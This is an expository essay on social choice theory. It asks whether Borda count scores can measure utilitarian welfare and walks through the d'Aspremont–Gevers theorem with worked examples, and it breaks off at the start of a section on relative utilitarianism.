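# The Borda count as a measure of social welfare, and the d'Aspremont–Gevers theorem on utilitarianism

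## What is the Borda count, and what would it mean for it to measure welfare?

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst. Every alternative earns points for its place in each ranking, and the one with the most points wins. With three alternatives, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place zero. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), who presented it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. Nicholas of Cusa had already recommended it in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Clubs and some public elections use it today.

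Borda points and utilities are different things, and whether points can stand in for utilities depends on what a ranking leaves out. The two are easy to equate because adding up points across voters resembles utilitarianism, which ranks alternatives by the total of everyone's welfare. A well-known theorem also seems to support reading a Borda score as a measure of social welfare. In 1977, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved which conditions force a planner to rank alternatives by the sum of utilities.

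### Points, votes and average places

An alternative is anything a group might choose or rank, such as a candidate, a policy or an outcome. A ranking is one voter's list of all the alternatives from best to worst, for now without ties, and a preference profile is a set of rankings, one for each voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a scoring rule as a method that assigns a fixed number of points to each place in a ranking, never more to a lower place than to a higher one, and adds up each alternative's points over all the voters. Plurality rule, the ordinary method of counting first choices, is the scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for the rest. The Borda count with m alternatives gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last, so each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative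 ranked below it. An alternative's Borda score is its total over all the voters.

Take nine voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Alternative a has five first places, for 10 points. Alternative b has seven second places and two first places, for 7 + 4 = 11 points. Alternative c has two second places and two first places, for 2 + 4 = 6 points. The Borda count ranks b first, although five of the nine voters, a majority, think a is best.

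Head-to-head votes give the same totals. If the voters choose between two alternatives at a time, a beats b by 5 to 4 and c by 5 to 4, while b beats c by 7 to 2. Across its two contests, a gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes, b gets 4 + 7 = 11 and c gets 4 + 2 = 6. These totals always match the Borda scores, because a voter who ranks b above another alternative votes for b in the contest between them.

The Borda count depends on how many votes an alternative wins, not how many contests. Alternative a wins both of its contests, which makes it the Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought such an alternative should be elected. But a wins both narrowly, while b loses one contest narrowly and wins the other heavily, and the Borda count credits b for the size of that win.

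Ranking the alternatives by average place, lowest first, gives the same order as the Borda count. A voter who puts an alternative in place r gives it m − r points, so with n voters its Borda score is n × (m − its average place). In the example, the average places are 17/9 for a, 16/9 for b and 21/9 for c, so b ranks first. Awarding 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0 doesn't change the order, because it adds nine points to every total. If voters may declare ties, an alternative usually also gets half a point from a voter for each other alternative that the voter finds exactly as good.

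### Utilities and their sum

A utility is a number that represents how well off a person is under an alternative. The utilitarian sum for an alternative is the plain, unweighted total of everyone's utility from it. A ranking shows which of two utilities is larger and nothing about how much larger, so many sets of utilities fit the same profile. Here are two that fit the nine voters, with the utilities of a, b and c in that order:

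| Voters | Ranking | b almost as good as a | b far worse than a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| 2 | b, c, a | 0, 10, 5 | 0, 10, 5 |
| 2 | c, b, a | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Sum | | 50, 75, 30 | 50, 35, 30 |

The two columns differ only in the utility that the five majority voters get from b. Option b has the largest sum when that utility is 9, a has the largest when it is 1, and the two tie when it is 4. If it is 5, halfway between the utilities of their best and worst options, the sums are 50, 55 and 30, which are five times the Borda scores. So the Borda count computes a utilitarian sum when voters' utilities fall in equal steps over the same range.

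The condition "over the same range" matters as much as "equal steps". Suppose the steps are still equal but the five majority voters have more at stake, so that their utilities are 14, 7 and 0 while everyone else's still run from 0 to 10. The sums become 70 for a and 65 for b, and the Borda winner is again the wrong choice for a utilitarian.

All this assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which is a substantial claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, or whether one person is better off than another, from comparisons of units, or whether one person gains more from a change than another loses. The utilitarian sum requires only comparisons of units. In the first column of utilities, a move from b to a raises the utility of the five majority voters by one unit each, 5 in total, and lowers that of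 the other four by a total of 30. In the second column, the five gain a total of 45 and the other four still lose 30. Adding 100 to one voter's utility from every alternative would make comparisons of levels meaningless, but it would raise all three sums equally and so would not change their order. Levels do matter for other principles, such as maximin, which ranks alternatives by how well off the worst-off person is.

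One reason to ask people for rankings instead of utilities is that rankings are easier to check. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that an observer can check a claim to prefer x to y by offering the person both, but no such experiment is known for utilities in general. Choices between lotteries do yield a numerical scale, but it captures a person's attitude to risk. Maskin doubts that this is the same as strength of preference, or that it should count in a choice that involves no risk. Numbers also give people more room to exaggerate than rankings do. If only rankings are available, the case for the Borda count has to be that they contain enough information about utilities to be worth adding up.

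### Borda's own reason for equal steps

Borda's memoir *On elections by ballot*, printed in 1784, argues that each step in a ranking should count the same. Borda considers a voter who has ranked A above B above C. B's merit might lie anywhere between the merits of A and C, so, he writes, "one has no reason to say" that the voter meant to place B nearer to A than to C, and the superiority of A over B must count the same as that of B over C. He adds that, since all electors are equal, a given place must have the same value whoever awards it. If last place is worth some amount of merit, second place is worth that plus one step, and first place is worth that plus two steps. The size of the step does not affect the result, so he sets it at one.

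Borda's example has 21 voters. Eight put A first and the other thirteen put A last. Of those thirteen, seven put B first and six put C first. Plurality rule elects A. With 3, 2 and 1 points, the totals are 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, so the plurality winner comes last and the plurality loser comes first. This is a strong case against plurality rule but a weaker one for the Borda count in particular. Barnett observes in *The French Connection* that C also beats both rivals head to head, a fact on which Borda did not comment, so Condorcet's method would have elected C too. The nine-voter profile is the harder test because the two methods give different results there.

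In the nine-voter profile, b's win depends on how many points a middle place earns. If a first place earns one point, a last place none and a middle place some fraction s, then a scores 5 and b scores 2 + 7s, so b wins only if s is greater than 3/7. The Borda count's equal steps make s one half, which is only slightly more than 3/7.

The argument for one half is that, since we do not know where the middle alternative lies between the top and the bottom, we should count it as halfway. This is a defensible guess, because if every position between the two is equally likely, the average position is the midpoint. But we still have not learned where any particular voter places the alternative. The guess works best when voters differ in ways that cancel out. If the five majority voters all have the same reason to think b barely better than c, treating b as halfway overrates it for all five, and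 the errors add up.

Borda appeals to equality, but the principle that every elector should have the same say is about power. It does not establish that every elector has the same amount at stake, which is a factual claim. Anyone who wants to read Borda's totals as welfare needs that claim. Borda himself did not, because he was writing about the merit of candidates for election and not about how well off the electors would be.

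Condorcet discussed the choice of point values in 1785. According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America, his remarks were aimed at the claim that there is no reason to suppose unequal steps. No reply from Borda is known.

Borda worked out when a candidate with the most first places is certain to win under his rule. In the worst case, every voter who does not rank the candidate first ranks them last, and a single rival is first on those ballots and second on the rest. With m candidates, the leader is then certain to win only with more than (m − 1)/m of the first places, which is more than two thirds when there are three candidates. In the nine-voter profile, a has five first places and would need seven to be certain of winning.

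### Arrow's theorem and what a ranking leaves out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions and asked which social welfare functions satisfy them, rather than examining voting rules one at a time. He used the term "social welfare function" for any rule, such as the Borda count, that turns a profile of rankings into one social ranking.

Arrow wanted the rule to work for every possible profile and always to return a ranking, perhaps with ties but without cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking must put x above y. No one may be a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the social order of two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least two people and three or more alternatives.

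The Borda count violates IIA. Suppose two of the five majority voters switch from ranking a, b, c to ranking a, c, b. No voter has changed their ranking of a against b, but b loses two points and c gains two. The scores become 10 for a, 9 for b and 8 for c, so a overtakes b. Whether this is a defect is disputed. Maskin argues that c's position is evidence of how strongly those voters prefer a to b, and that a rule should be free to use it.

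Arrow deliberately used only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. In 1970, Amartya Sen widened the framework so that adding utilities could at least be considered. In Sen's version, the rule takes in a utility function for each person and still returns one social ranking. Such a rule is called a social welfare functional, whereas Arrow's rule, which takes in only rankings, is a social welfare function. Sen also showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds with utility functions if one person's scale cannot be compared with another's. If people's gains can be compared, the utilitarian sum becomes available.

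The utilitarian sum also satisfies the version of IIA for utilities, under which the social order of a and b may depend only on people's utilities from a and b. Both rules add up numbers across people, but changing people's utilities from c can change the Borda scores of a and b without changing their utility sums.

The two sets of utilities in the table above produce the same nine rankings. Any Arrow social welfare function, including the Borda count, must therefore give the same answer for both, but the utilitarian sum gives different answers. So no rule that uses only rankings can always find the alternative with the largest sum.

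### Three things "approximates welfare" can mean

Even if the Borda count cannot always match the utilitarian sum, it might approximate it. People can mean quite different things by this, and support for one claim is not support for the others.

Some mean that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms about how a society should rank alternatives. Villar argues this way in *Old rockers*, a 2023 working paper. He takes a voter's utility from an alternative to be the number of alternatives the voter finds worse, assumes that gains on this scale are comparable between voters, and cites d'Aspremont and Gevers for the conclusion that welfare must be the sum of these utilities. That sum is the Borda score by definition. The argument depends on the premise that the number of alternatives a voter finds worse than a given one measures how good that one is for the voter, and this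 premise needs defending.

On a weaker, statistical reading, the Borda winner may have the highest expected sum of unknown utilities, given some view of how likely various utilities are. This is known to hold when utilities are drawn independently and uniformly. In the nine-voter example, suppose each voter's best alternative is worth 10, their worst is worth 0, and their middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere in between, independently of the other voters. The expected sums are then 50, 55 and 30, so b has the highest. But a still has a larger actual sum than b in about 26 per cent of cases.

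A guarantee would have to cover those cases too, by limiting how much welfare the Borda count can lose whatever the utilities behind the rankings are. With the same fixed range of 0 to 10, the worst case in this profile is that everyone who ranks b second thinks it scarcely better than their last choice. Total utility under b is then little more than 20, when it would have been 50 under a. If people's utilities need not span the same range, the loss has no limit, because the five majority voters could care a thousand times as much as the other four, or more.

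## What did d'Aspremont and Gevers prove?

If rankings alone cannot identify the largest sum of utilities, a utilitarian needs more information. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) work out what kind of information leads to the utilitarian sum and what kinds lead to other rules. They imagine a planner who has a utility function for each person and wants to combine them into one social ranking. The planner, they write, is "concerned with social welfare judgements, not with committee decisions", so their subject excludes voting rules.

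The society has a finite number of people and at least three alternatives. Person i's utility from alternative x, as the planner sees it, is u(x, i). These utilities lie within finite bounds, as they must when the number of alternatives is finite. The planner uses one of Sen's social welfare functionals, which must work for every possible utility profile.

### What the planner can compare

Utilities, like temperatures, are measured on scales that are partly conventional. Suppose every room in a house has a thermometer with the same size of degree but its own zero. Someone who reads them at two different times can tell whether the kitchen has warmed up more than the bedroom, but not which room is warmer. An invariance axiom requires the planner to rank the alternatives in the same way under any two utility profiles that differ only by a change of convention.

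The main axioms differ in which changes count as conventional. In each formula, φ is a strictly increasing function, β is positive, and a subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

| Axiom | Permitted change to u(x, i) | What the planner can compare |
|---|---|---|
| ON (ordinal, non-comparable) | φᵢ(u(x, i)) | Which alternative each person prefers |
| CN (cardinal, non-comparable) | αᵢ + βᵢu(x, i) | Also the relative sizes of one person's own gains |
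| CO (co-ordinal) | φ(u(x, i)) | Who is better off than whom |
| IOU (individual origins of utilities) | αᵢ + βu(x, i) | One person's gain with another's loss |
| CC (co-cardinal) | α + βu(x, i) | Both levels and gains between people |

If Ann, Ben and Cara have utilities (1, 5, 3) from x and (4, 2, 3) from y, a move from x to y raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Ben's by 3. Under IOU, the planner can add 10 to both of Ann's utilities, making them 11 and 14. Ann then goes from worst off to best off under x, so comparisons of utility levels are meaningless, but she still gains 3 from the move. Under CO, the planner can square all six numbers, giving (1, 25, 9) and (16, 4, 9). Their order stays the same, but Ann now gains 15 while Ben loses 21, so comparisons of gains and losses are meaningless.

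An axiom that permits more changes leaves the planner with less information and is harder to satisfy, so ON is the strongest of the five and CC the weakest.

CN gives each person a proper scale, but it amounts to the same thing as ON once the order of two alternatives may depend only on utilities from those two. A planner comparing two alternatives then sees only two numbers for each person, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the line explicitly. If φ moves a person's utilities from p and q to φ(p) and φ(q), a line with slope (φ(q) − φ(p))/(q − p) moves them to the same places. A scale derived from each person's choices between lotteries is therefore not enough by itself to escape Arrow's theorem.

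### The theorem

The other three axioms of the theorem are not about measurement. The utility version of IIA, which the 1977 paper labels IR, lets the ranking of x and y depend only on people's utilities from those two options. Strong Pareto makes x and y tie if everyone has the same utility from both, and puts x above y if someone has more utility from x and no one has less. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when people exchange utility functions.

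D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that exactly one social welfare functional satisfies IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity and IOU. It is the utilitarian sum, under which x is at least as good as y if and only if

Σᵢ u(x, i) ≥ Σᵢ u(y, i).

It is easy to check that the sum satisfies all four axioms. For IOU, the permitted change multiplies both totals by β and then adds the same amount to each, so the larger total stays larger. It is harder to prove that no other rule satisfies them.

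### From alternatives to lists of numbers

The first step of the proof is to show that IIA and strong Pareto together require the planner to rank alternatives using only their utility vectors. An alternative's utility vector lists everyone's utility from it, such as (1, 5, 3).

To see this, suppose x gives people the vector a, y gives them b, and the planner ranks x at least as high as y. In some other profile, two different alternatives w and z give people a and b. We can construct a third profile in which x and w both give a, while y and z both give b. By IIA, x is still at least as good as y. By strong Pareto, w ties with x and z ties with y, because everyone gets the same utility from both alternatives in each pair. So w is at least as good as z, and by IIA this also holds in the profile where w and z first appeared.

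When the two pairs overlap, the argument takes more steps and needs a spare alternative to hold one of the vectors while the others change places. This is one reason the theorem requires at least three alternatives. With only two, IIA would impose no restriction, since the two alternatives would make up the whole profile.

The planner now has to find one ranking of utility vectors, which then determines the order of any two alternatives in any profile. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this property formal welfarism. Under formal welfarism, a planner can't rank x above y because y violates someone's rights, unless the violation affects the utilities.

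### Sorting and subtracting

Anonymity now lets the planner reorder the numbers in a vector. Suppose (1, 5) were better than (5, 1). If the two people exchanged utility functions, the same alternative would still be better by anonymity, but its vector would now be (5, 1). Then (5, 1) would also be better than (1, 5), which is a contradiction, so the two vectors must tie. Repeated exchanges can put any vector in increasing order without changing how good it is.

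IOU allows a second operation. The planner may subtract any number from the first entry of both vectors, a different number from the second entry of both, and so on. The proof always subtracts the smaller of the two entries in each place. For Ann, Ben and Cara it goes like this:

| Step | From x | From y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 5, 3) | (4, 2, 3) |
| Sort | (1, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 4) |
| Subtract 1, 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
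| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

No step has changed which vector is better, and the last two are identical, so they tie. Therefore x and y tie as well.

The same thing happens with any two vectors with equal totals. Each subtraction lowers both totals by the same amount. After the first round no entry is negative, and every later round makes at least one more entry zero. Since the totals stay equal, one vector cannot reach zero before the other.

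When the totals differ, the proof takes one more step. Suppose x gives (1, 5, 6), a total of 12, and y still gives (4, 2, 3), a total of 9. Subtracting an equal share of the difference, 1, from each entry of x's vector gives (0, 4, 5), which totals 9 and so ties with y. But everyone is better off with (1, 5, 6) than with (0, 4, 5), so by strong Pareto x is better than y.

The proof never changes the unit of utility. Once the problem is about vectors, it also doesn't use the part of strong Pareto that deals with a gain for only some people. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, accordingly prove a stronger version, which has a weaker invariance axiom, with a fixed unit and a separate zero for each person, and requires only that a gain for everyone be an improvement. Anonymity gives each person's utility equal weight in the sum. Without it,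 as d'Aspremont and Gevers show in their 2002 survey, IOU still leads to a sum if the planner also requires continuity (small changes in utility must not cause abrupt reversals), but each person's utility may carry a different weight.

The sorting and subtracting argument appeared earlier in Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), where he studied how one person should choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Each action has a payoff in each possible state, just as each alternative has a utility for each person. If neither relabeling the states nor adding a constant to every payoff in one state affects the choice, the chooser must add up each action's payoffs, which amounts to treating all the states as equally likely. D'Aspremont and Gevers call their theorem a "straightforward adaptation" of this result.

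### Other information, other rules

The utilitarian sum satisfies two further axioms that the theorem does not need. Separability requires that people who are indifferent between all the alternatives have no influence on the ranking, however well or badly off they are. Minimal equity excludes a single rule, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. Its opposite is leximin, which ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, then by that of the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on up. If the planner keeps IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity and changes only the invariance axiom, the outcome changes completely:

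| Invariance axiom | Comparisons between people | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| ON or CN | None | None |
| IOU | Gains and losses | Utilitarian sum |
| CO | Levels | Leximin |

The first row is Arrow's theorem. Under ON, IIA and strong Pareto leave only dictatorship, and anonymity rules that out too. The conflict appears when two people have utilities (1, 2) from one alternative and (2, 1) from another, and everyone else's utilities are the same from both. By anonymity, the two vectors tie. Under ON, rescaling the second person's utilities alone can't change the ranking. If 1 stays at 1 and 2 becomes 5, then (1, 5) must tie with (2, 1), and therefore with (1, 2). But the second person is better off with (1, 5) and no one is worse off, so strong Pareto ranks (1, 5) above (1, 2). The rescaling, 4u − 3, is linear, so the same contradiction arises under CN.

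Under CO the planner can see who is worse off but cannot weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose Ann's welfare is 2 under x and 1 under y, Ben's is 50 under x and 100 under y, and no one else is affected. Choosing x over y gives Ann 1 more and Ben 50 less. But CO allows the planner to replace 1, 2, 50 and 100 with 1, 49, 50 and 51, so that Ann gains 48 and Ben loses 1. The planner must rank x and y the same way in both cases. With anonymity and separability, the same ranking must hold in every conflict between two people in which one is worse off than the other whichever alternative is chosen. The planner must therefore always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. The two alternatives cannot always tie, because then they would still tie if Ann gained slightly more from x, which would violate strong Pareto.

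Always siding with the better-off leads to leximax. Minimal equity, an axiom that d'Aspremont and Gevers say "requires no comments", rules out leximax and leaves leximin. Leximin resembles a dictatorship of a position, that of the worst-off person who is not indifferent, rather than of a named individual. Other positions could hold that power if the planner gave up separability. Blackorby and Bossert report that CO, anonymity, continuity and the weak form of Pareto allow a planner to rank alternatives by the utility of any one fixed position, including the median.

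Leximin and the utilitarian sum can disagree. The sum ranks (1, 5, 3) and (4, 2, 3) equally, but leximin prefers the second because its worst-off person has 2 rather than 1. Leximin also prefers (4, 2, 3) to (1, 5, 6), although the total falls from 12 to 9.

### Is IOU a fact about information or a view about fairness?

A utilitarian is indifferent between the utility distributions (3, 3, 3) and (9, 0, 0). D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that many critics object to this lack of concern for distribution, which they say is "of course built in the invariance axiom IOU". Under that axiom the planner cannot tell who is badly off, so no acceptable rule can give the badly off any priority. However, if people have the same utility function and each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, a utilitarian will favour equal incomes, because they make the sum of utilities largest.

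The theorem is a strong argument for someone who can compare gains but not levels, but it is hard to say who that would be. Evidence that Ann gains more from a medicine than Ben does will often be evidence about how ill each of them was to begin with. In the 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers grant that IOU may seem less natural than CC, and in their 2002 survey they recommend IOU mainly to someone who wants to allow as little comparison between people as possible.

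A planner who can compare levels might still adopt IOU on the ground that levels ought not to matter. Blackorby and colleagues state this moral position openly with their axiom of incremental equity, which requires a given gain in utility to be equally good whoever receives it. Together with the weak form of Pareto, the axiom yields the utilitarian sum without any assumption about what the planner can measure. It also makes clear what the dispute is about, because a critic who thinks a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off will reject it. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will see the axiom as a principle of equity.

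The reduction to utility vectors also has moral content. It rests on the milder half of strong Pareto, the rule that two alternatives tie if everyone is equally well off in both. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin, Blackorby and Bossert defend this rule by arguing that if one alternative is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks making empty gestures that benefit nobody. The defence is most convincing when utility covers everything that makes a life go well, including liberty and autonomy. With a narrower measure, such as pleasure or income, two alternatives could give everyone the same utility and still differ in something that matters to them.

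### Utilitarianism when levels are comparable

In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), Maskin called the informational basis of the earlier theorem "somewhat arbitrary" and tried to reach the same conclusion under CC, where the planner can compare both levels and gains. He kept IIA, strong Pareto and anonymity, and replaced the restriction on information with separability and continuity.

The proof first uses continuity, IIA and strong Pareto to represent the ranking by a continuous function of everyone's utilities. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, separability then lets this function be written as a sum with one term per person. Anonymity makes the terms the same function, so the planner must add up g(u) for some increasing function g. At this stage g could still be curved, as it would be if the planner added up the square roots of positive utilities, which would favour equality.

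CC requires g to be a straight line. If g is the square root, the utilities (4, 4) and (9, 1) tie, because 2 + 2 = 3 + 1. Adding 7 to every utility is only a change of convention under CC, so the tie should remain. But the scores become about 6.63 for (11, 11) and 6.83 for (16, 8), so the square-root rule violates CC.

The general argument, slightly rearranged from Maskin's, sets g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1 and lets t be the level at which g equals 1/2. Two people at t then tie with one at 1 and one at 0. Since CC lets the planner shift and stretch the whole scale, g must reach the midpoint of its values at any two levels a fraction t of the way from the lower level to the higher. So g is 1/4 at t² and 3/4 at 2t − t². Applying the rule again between those two levels, g is 1/2 at 3t² − 2t³. But g equals 1/2 only at t, so 3t² − 2t³ = t, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is t = 1/2. The midpoint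 in utility is therefore always the midpoint in g, and since g is continuous, it must be a straight line.

This is a better argument for utilitarianism than the original because it does not start by assuming that the planner cannot tell who is worst off. It still depends on two assumptions that an opponent can dispute.

Under CC, utility has no meaningful zero. Maskin cites Sen's suggestion that there may be a level "below which misery dominates". If so, adding 7 to everyone's utility could lift people out of misery, and a planner would have good reason to change the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, which adds up utilities but gives extra weight to those below zero. It satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability, and violates only CC. Such a zero is standard in population ethics, where it marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth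 avoiding.

The other is continuity, which rules out leximin even though it sounds like a technical convenience. Leximin ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1), but the ranking reverses if the first person's utility in (1, 100) falls by any amount, however small. Continuity does not allow such jumps. A defender of leximin will reply that the jump follows from giving absolute priority to the worst-off, which is the point of the rule.

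### How little else survives

D'Aspremont and Gevers end their 1977 paper by calling CC the natural invariance axiom and asking which rules, besides the utilitarian sum and leximin, satisfy it together with the five axioms both rules share. Gevers and Deschamps answered this for societies of at least three people in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), a result Blackorby and Bossert call "quite remarkable". Apart from leximin, every rule that satisfies these axioms can differ from the utilitarian sum only in how it treats ties. For example, a planner could rank by total utility and use leximin when totals are equal, which would put (4, 2, 3) above (1, 5, 3). The restriction to three or more people matters because, with only two, strong Pareto already implies separability.

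So a planner who accepts these axioms cannot compromise between maximising the total and giving the worst-off absolute priority. Many people would like such a compromise, but the usual candidates violate separability. The generalised Gini rules, for example, rank people from worst-off to best-off and give more weight to the lower places. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and Ann and Ben have utilities (10, 30) from x and (15, 21) from y. If Cara has 40 from both, x scores 130 and y scores 127. If Cara has 0 from both, x scores 50 and y scores 51. Cara is equally well off under x and y, yet her utility level determines which scores higher, because it changes Ann's place from worst-off to second worst-off.

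The main disagreement is over whether this is a defect. Someone who thinks Ann's claim depends only on how well off she is and what she stands to gain will regard Cara as irrelevant and find separability compelling. But someone who cares about inequality as such thinks Ann's place relative to other people also matters, and so has no reason to accept the axiom.

All of these theorems assume that the planner has already chosen the utility numbers. In 2002 d'Aspremont and Gevers described the choice of comparable utilities as "probably the least consensual element" of the approach, and two planners who both add up utilities can reach opposite conclusions from different numbers. Anonymity gives a unit of utility the same weight whoever receives it, but it does not determine how many units each person has at stake. In the example of the nine voters, a difference in those amounts was enough to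 change the winner.

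## Does their theorem support the Borda count?

The theorem does not support the Borda count. Only the utilitarian rule, which ranks options by the sum of utilities, satisfies all of the theorem's four axioms. The Borda count satisfies three but fails independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the first step of the proof depends on.

### The axioms one by one

A planner who receives utilities can still use the Borda count by reading off each person's ranking and ignoring everything else. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers define it as a social welfare functional in this way. For people without ties, let B(x, i) be the Borda points that person i gives x. Then x ranks at least as high as y if and only if

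Σᵢ B(x, i) ≥ Σᵢ B(y, i).

This rule satisfies strong Pareto. If everyone gets at least as much utility from x as from y, then any alternative a person finds worse than y is also worse for them than x, so everyone gives x at least as many points as y. Anyone who gets strictly more utility from x also ranks y below x, which gives x at least one extra point. The rule satisfies anonymity because the totals don't depend on who contributes which points.

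The Borda count depends only on how each person ranks the alternatives. Any increasing change to the utilities, even a different one for each person, leaves those rankings the same, so the Borda count satisfies ON. It therefore also satisfies IOU, which requires invariance only to shifts of origin and a common change of unit. The utilitarian sum satisfies IOU too, but it does so while comparing the sizes of people's gains, which the Borda count ignores.

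By Arrow's theorem, a rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and ON must violate IIA. To see how, suppose each of the nine voters gets utility 10 from their first choice, 5 from their second and 0 from their third. Then the five majority voters' utility from c rises from 0 to 7, so their ranking changes from a, b, c to a, c, b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score before | 10 | 11 | 6 |
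| Borda score after | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Utility sum before | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| Utility sum after | 50 | 55 | 65 |

Both rules now put c first, which is reasonable. But the Borda count also reverses its ranking of a and b, although no one's utility from either has changed. No ranking of utility vectors can therefore reproduce the Borda count, so the sorting and subtracting steps in the proof can't be applied to it.

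### What if the points are the utilities?

Villar's argument seems to get around this, because it takes a voter's Borda points to be the voter's utilities. If the points are utilities, and the theorem requires the planner to add up utilities, the Borda count follows.

But the theorem concerns a rule that must work for every utility profile, and profiles of Borda points are a very small part of that range. Adding a constant to someone's utilities or changing the unit doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change their Borda points. This means that two different profiles of Borda points never differ only by such a change. IOU therefore never requires the planner to treat them alike, and it excludes no rule for these profiles.

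The planner could then square the points before adding them, giving 4, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. With points in place of utilities, this rule satisfies all four axioms on the narrow range, just as the Borda count does. In the original nine-voter profile it gives 20 to a, 15 to b and 10 to c, so a wins instead of b. The theorem was supposed to justify equal steps, but on this range its axioms also allow unequal ones.

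A defender of the Borda count could instead adopt the utilitarian sum for all utility profiles and separately claim that Borda points are the right utilities to use. The theorem would then support adding the utilities, but it would not support the claim about Borda points. That claim is hard to believe because the points depend on which other options are on the list. The two voters who rank b, c, a each give b two more points than a. If c drops out, they each give b only one more. Removing c does not change how well off they would be under a or b, but it halves their supposed gain from choosing b over a.

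### The rules that remain without IIA

Someone who likes the Borda count might prefer to give up IIA and keep the other three axioms. The Borda count satisfies those three, but so do many other rules. The 2002 survey describes a family of generalised Borda methods, which apply an increasing function, such as squaring, to every B(x, i) before adding the results.

Another rule that qualifies is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst available alternative to 1 for their best and then adds them up. Person i's rescaled utility from x is

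(u(x, i) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the person's lowest and highest utilities over the alternatives. A person who is indifferent between all of them counts as 0 throughout.

| Rule | IIA | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | IOU | ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared Borda points | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
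| Relative utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Relative utilitarianism takes account of where each person's middle alternatives lie between their best and worst, but not of how much each person has at stake. When the five majority voters have utilities of 14, 7 and 0 and everyone else's run from 0 to 10 in equal steps, it ranks b above a by 5.5 to 5, as the Borda count does, while the utilitarian sum favours a. If the five instead get 10 from a but only 1 from b, relative utilitarianism agrees with the utilitarian sum and ranks a above b, by 5 to 3.5, but the Borda count still ranks b above a.

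### The cake

D'Aspremont and Gevers judge the Borda count directly in the 2002 survey. They object that, throughout the generalised family, the gap between two neighbouring alternatives in a person's ranking comes from "a mechanical process which is foreign to equity considerations". Their example is three selfish people with an equal claim to a cake. In every division on the list, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest evenly.

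The two richer people always want the first person to have less, and they outnumber the first person, so the Borda count ranks the divisions from most unequal to least unequal. D'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the method may be decent for politics but is "a nonstarter in the social evaluation competition". Majority voting produces the same ranking here, and they say it is no better for assessing equity.

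The example gives no utilities, so to compare the Borda count with its rivals, suppose everyone's utility is the natural logarithm of their share. Each extra bit of cake then matters less the more a person has. Let the first person's share be 0.001, 0.1 or 0.3.

| First person's share | Share of each of the others | Borda score | Sum of utilities | Sum of rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
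| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 4 | −8.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 3 | −3.90 | 2.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 2 | −3.30 | 1.00 |

The Borda count chooses the division that leaves the first person with a thousandth of the cake. The utilitarian sum chooses the nearly equal division, and relative utilitarianism chooses the one in between.

The objection is sound, but it applies to more than Borda's equal steps. Suppose that in another cake the first person gets 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and the other two split the rest. The first person wants more and the others want the first person to have less, so the three rankings have the same pattern as before. This time the Borda count chooses 0.5, the most equal division on the list, and so does the utilitarian sum. Any rule that uses only rankings and ignores the names of the alternatives must treat the two cakes alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The planner has no information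 about who is poor, and no choice of points can supply it.

### Does relative utilitarianism do better?

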